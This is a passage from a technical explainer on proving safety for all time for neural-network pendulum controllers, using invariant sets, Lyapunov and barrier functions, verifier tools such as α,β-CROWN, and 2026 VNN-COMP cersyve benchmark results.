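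No controller with this motor can make a box invariant if the box includes speeds above 0.3 rad/s.

A slanted region does much better because it leaves out the states that lean and fall outwards at the same time. For the same controller, the parallelogram

|θ + 0.234ω| ≤ 0.38 and |θ − 0.284ω| ≤ 0.42

is also invariant. After one step from any state in it, the first quantity is at most 0.376 and the second at most 0.418. The parallelogram includes speeds of up to 1.54 rad/s and about 1.2 per cent of the pendulum's possible states, roughly 30 times as many as the first box. It contains every start with θ between −0.2 and 0.2 and ω between −0.1 and 0.1, and it lies within 0.4 rad of upright. A requirement that earlier applied to 20 steps therefore holds for all time with this controller.

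The motor saturates over most of the parallelogram, so the proof depends on the clip.

### What the motor can defend

The torque limit restricts every invariant set near the top, whatever the network. If the rod is more than 0.41 rad from upright and not already moving back, it falls even at full opposing torque, so no invariant set that keeps the rod above the horizontal can include that state.

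The rod's speed also affects whether it can recover. If the rod passes upright at 1.7 rad/s and the motor immediately applies full opposing torque, the rod stops at 0.35 rad and comes back. At 1.75 rad/s, it is still moving outwards when it passes 0.41 rad, and no controller can stop it from falling.

The quantity θ + 0.234ω combines the two effects. With sin θ replaced by θ, one step without torque multiplies this quantity by 1.213, and full opposing torque subtracts 0.085. It can therefore shrink only when it is below 0.085/0.213, or about 0.40. The parallelogram's limit is 0.38, so a better network could extend the region very little in that direction.

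A control barrier function lets a designer study the motor's limit before training anything. This function, h, is positive inside a proposed safe region, and at every state in the region some permitted control keeps h from falling too fast. Stating that condition normally requires "for every state" and "there is a control" quantifiers that VNN-LIB lacks. Li and colleagues remove the "there is a control" quantifier for plants whose equations are linear in the control, because the best control is then always at a corner of the permitted set. The pendulum's permitted torques run from −2 to 2, so the verifier only has to take the larger of two expressions, one for each end. A successful check shows that the motor is strong enough to keep the pendulum in the region, but a separate proof is still needed for the network.

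### Proving that the rod settles

A rod in an invariant set might swing back and forth for ever. To prove that it settles, the designer needs a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the upright state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x with V(x) < c,

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The region {V < c} is then invariant, because V cannot rise back to c, and V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step. Control engineers call the set of starts from which the system settles its region of attraction, and {V < c} is a provable part of it.

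The small box already supplies such a function for the controller −20θ − 4ω:

V(θ, ω) = max(20|θ|, 5|ω|).

V is below 1 exactly inside the box. Since |θ′| is at most 0.8875|θ| + 0.02|ω|, the term 20|θ′| is at most 0.968 V. A similar calculation shows that 5|ω′| is at most 0.963 V. The condition therefore holds with κ = 0.03 and c = 1. V is piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly.

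The effect of the clip shows when c increases:

| | With the torque limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest c for which V decreases | 1.26 | 22.6 |
| Angles in the region (rad) | up to 0.063 | up to 1.13 |
| Speeds in the region (rad/s) | up to 0.25 | up to 4.5 |
| Largest torque the controller asks for (N m) | 2.3 | 41 |

Deleting the clip multiplies the region's area by about 320, but the claim is false for the real motor in nearly all of the added area. The motor causes only part of the shrinkage on the left, though. The parallelogram shows that this motor can keep the rod up from a much larger region, and a V with slanted level sets could prove that the rod settles from more of that region.

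Scaling the parallelogram into a Lyapunov function doesn't work. The full set is invariant, but smaller copies are not, because near upright the second quantity can grow for a few steps before it shrinks. One way around this is to use bounded reachability to prove that every run from the parallelogram enters the small box within some number of steps, then use V to prove that the run settles from there.

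### The condition as one graph

α,β-CROWN checks such a condition over a box of inputs, but a Lyapunov region is usually not a box. Requiring V to decrease over a whole surrounding box B is too strict. For the pendulum, suppose B contains angles up to 0.5 rad and speeds up to 2 rad/s. A rod at rest at 0.5 rad falls whatever torque the network outputs, so the decrease condition may be false there even for an excellent controller.

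Li and colleagues instead require, for every x in B, that

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B, or V(x) ≥ c.

The last alternative exempts states outside the region. The requirement that g(x) be in B matters when V is a trained network, because the set {V < c} may extend beyond B, where nobody has checked the condition. If the condition holds, the part of {V < c} inside B is invariant and every run that starts there settles.

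For the pendulum, the computation graph has these parts:

1. The controller takes θ and ω and outputs a torque.
2. A clip cuts the torque to ±2 N m. The operators that α,β-CROWN supports include min, max and the hard tanh, so the clip can be 2 hardtanh(v/2) or a min and a max.
3. The plant computes θ′ and ω′.
4. One copy of V takes the old state, and a second copy takes the new one.
5. The last nodes compute V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) and join it with V(x), θ′ and ω′ in a single output array.

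Because the lean, the torque and the change in V are all in one graph, the bounds can keep track of how they depend on each other. The "and" splits into five requirements, one for the decrease in V and one for each of the four edges of B. Each requirement is joined by "or" to V(x) ≥ c. The verifier finishes with a small box of states as soon as its bounds prove one of the two alternatives for the whole box. If they prove neither, it splits the box.

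The upright state needs special treatment because V(g(x)) and V(x) are both zero there. Even slightly loose bounds would prevent a proof, and splitting would go on indefinitely. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance, one millionth in their example code. With κ = 0.03, the proof then shows only that V falls to about 0.00003. For the function above, that means an angle within two millionths of a radian of upright, which is too small for any sensor on a real pendulum to detect.

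Li and colleagues also give a version for continuous time. V must decrease along the plant's differential equation, so the graph must include the gradient of V, which α,β-CROWN computes by adding nodes. The condition does not apply in a small region around upright, and the motion must point inwards at the edges of B. This version assumes the controller updates the torque at every instant, so, as with the competition pendulum, the verdict may not hold if a computer keeps the torque fixed between control steps.

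### Cutting away states that need no proof

The excuse V(x) ≥ c also helps the verifier to save work through domain clipping, which cuts the search region and not the torque.

Suppose the verifier is examining the box with θ between 0.2 and 0.6 and ω between 0 and 1, and only states with θ + 0.234ω ≤ 0.38 belong to the proposed region. Because ω is at least 0, θ can be at most 0.38, and because θ is at least 0.2, ω can be at most 0.77. The verifier can shrink the box to these limits, which removes 65 per cent of its area, and then bound the network over what remains. *Clip-and-Verify* calls this relaxed clipping. With a single linear constraint, it requires only one short formula for each variable.

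The new box still contains some states beyond the slanted line. Complete clipping keeps the line as a constraint when bounding each neuron. For θ + 0.284ω, which is used to calculate the next step, the largest value is 0.88 on the original box, 0.60 on the smaller box and 0.42 once the line is included. An ordinary linear-programming solver could find the 0.42 bound, but calling one for every neuron in every box takes too long. The paper's procedure took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor, while Gurobi, stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy.

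Across the paper's benchmarks, domain clipping reduced the number of boxes and other subproblems by up to 96 per cent. The reduction for a pendulum depends on how much of each box lies outside the region, and the original search may already be quick on a two-dimensional problem.

### Finding the region by training

For a network of practical size, V is harder to guess than in the example above, so researchers train V as a second network. This training has a difficulty that ordinary training doesn't, because a single counterexample anywhere in the region makes the proof fail.

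Yang and colleagues start from a constraint function h that is at most zero in safe states. For the pendulum, h could be |θ| − 0.4. They define V(x) as the largest value h ever takes on the run that starts at x, so V(x) ≤ 0 means that the run is safe for ever. This V is not a Lyapunov function, since it doesn't have to decrease to zero, but the region {V ≤ 0} is invariant. It satisfies

V(x) = max(h(x), V(g(x))),

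because the worst moment of a run is either now or later. Training a network to satisfy this equation directly is unstable, so the usual method gives later moments slightly less weight. That makes the region too large. Even perfect training would then include some starts that eventually violate the constraint, and ordinary approximation errors add more.

Yang and colleagues therefore follow this pre-training with a search for counterexamples in large batches, and retrain the network on those they find. The search concentrates on the edge of the region, turning its steps to run along the edge so that it can move further without leaving. When it stops finding counterexamples, an exact mixed-integer solver looks for any that remain, and the network goes back to training whenever the solver finds one.

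Retraining can shrink the region, because the easiest way to remove a counterexample is often to exclude its starting state. In some of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the region disappeared. A verifier would still report a proof, because an empty region contains no state that could break either condition. To counter the shrinking, Yang and colleagues identify safe states that enter the region in one step, which must also be safe for ever, and train V to include them. Reports of a successful certificate should also give the size of its region.

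Other groups have trained the controller and its Lyapunov function together. In 2024, Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and colleagues used a fast search for counterexamples during training and ran the verifier only on the finished networks. Certified training with branch and bound, or CT-BaB, instead computes provable bounds during training and splits regions where those bounds are too loose. According to Ladner and colleagues, CT-BaB produced the controller and Lyapunov function in LSNC-ReLU. The two-stage Zubov method of 2025 works in continuous time and expands the training region as its estimate of the region of attraction grows.

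### cersyve and its results in 2026

Yang and colleagues' certificates became the VNN-COMP benchmark cersyve. Each of its nine control tasks has two to six state variables and comes with two certificates, one from pre-training and one from fine-tuning. Each file combines V with the controller, the plant and the constraint, and outputs V(x) and either h(x) or V(g(x)). A counterexample is a state where V(x) is at most zero and the other output is at least zero. The input region is the entire bounded state space, not a small box around one starting state.

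Yang and colleagues require the controller to be piecewise linear and to choose from a permitted set of controls. A clipped controller meets both conditions. The competition files use only linear layers, residual connections and ReLUs, so any limit on the control must be encoded as ReLUs in the file, and a tool needs no Clip operator. The plant must also be piecewise linear, which a pendulum is not because its dynamics include a sine. For nonlinear plants, the method uses a network trained to approximate the motion. As with LSNC-ReLU, the proof then applies only to the approximation unless someone bounds its error.

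One of the nine tasks is the double integrator, a mass that a force pushes along a line. The competition report does not name the tasks or break down the scores by task, so nobody can read a pendulum result from it. The 2026 competition used 12 instances, with about 90 seconds for each:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck | 6 | 6 |
| PyRAT, CORA | 5 | 6 |
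| ACT | 3 | 6 |
| NNV | 1 | 4 |
| SuperSimple, n2v, SobolBox | 0 | 6 |

The even split may mean that the pre-trained certificates failed and the fine-tuned ones passed, as one would expect from the training method.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for counterexamples by gradient descent and then computes one set of linear bounds over the whole region, without splitting it. It found all six counterexamples but completed no proofs. These results show that on this benchmark, faulty certificates are easy to refute, but a proof over the whole state space needs splitting or some other refinement.

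The results also suggest that such proofs now take less time. Yang and colleagues report that verifying a fairly small certificate for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours. In 2026, three tools solved every instance in the benchmark within its short time limits. The comparison is rough because the networks and computers differ, and because Yang and colleagues trained their networks to have fewer linear pieces to speed up verification.

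### Borrowing a proof from control theory

VerSAILLE (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves safety for all time without training a certificate. It starts from an existing proof about a whole family of controllers, which a person constructed using a theorem prover. This proof gives a set of permitted actions for each state and shows that any controller that always chooses a permitted action is safe for ever. The proof is written in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion, so it also covers the time between control steps.

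VerSAILLE turns the permitted actions into a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, so only an open-loop check remains. For the clipped pendulum, the parallelogram could serve as the invariant set. For example, a rod passing upright at 1.4 rad/s stays in it if the torque is between −2 and −0.41 N m. A verifier would have to show that the network's output falls in the permitted range at every state in the set. A designer could then retrain the network and repeat only this check, whereas a learned V might no longer fit the new controller.

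The permitted range changes with the state and may involve products of variables or, for the pendulum, a sine. This makes it harder to check than the box-to-box properties that most network verifiers accept. Constructing the original proof also takes an expert's time.

### The proof assumes exact arithmetic and an exact model

The main objection to all these proofs is that the real system differs from the one in the theorem because of rounding, sensor errors and an inexact model. Such errors matter more for a proof about all time because they recur at every step. If a set is only just invariant, an error of one ten-millionth can put the rod's state outside it, where the proof no longer applies.

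A margin in the Lyapunov condition allows for small errors. In Li and colleagues' version, a disturbance may raise V by a bounded amount at every step, and the region stays invariant if that amount is at most κc. In the pendulum example, κ = 0.03 and c = 1, so a disturbance may add up to 0.03 to V at each step. A torque error of 1 N m adds at most 0.75, so the proof still holds for ever with a torque error of 0.04 N m at every step. Since the controller multiplies the angle by 20, the proof also holds with an angle sensor error of 0.002 rad, provided the torque has no other error. Single-precision rounding errors are thousands of times smaller than either of these limits.

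Mixed-integer solvers require some margin anyway. Yang and colleagues point out that these solvers accept answers that break a constraint by a small tolerance, so a condition that holds with no margin looks violated. Rounding inside the verifier is a separate problem, since it could in principle produce a false proof. PyRAT's team claims the tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. Ladner and colleagues note that many other verification algorithms implicitly assume real-number arithmetic.

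In 2025, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert extended the VerSAILLE approach to finite precision. They model errors in sensing, computing and applying the control as an opponent who may change each value by a bounded amount, and prove that the system stays safe whatever the opponent does. They then choose a number format for the network with enough digits to keep its rounding errors within that bound. The guarantee therefore covers the program as it runs, rounding included, and the format need not be more precise than safety requires.

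The remaining issue is whether the plant model matches the real pendulum. If the real rod is heavier than the modeled one, the verifier can treat the difference as a disturbance only if the designer knows how large it can be. The designer has to find that limit by measuring the rod and the motor.
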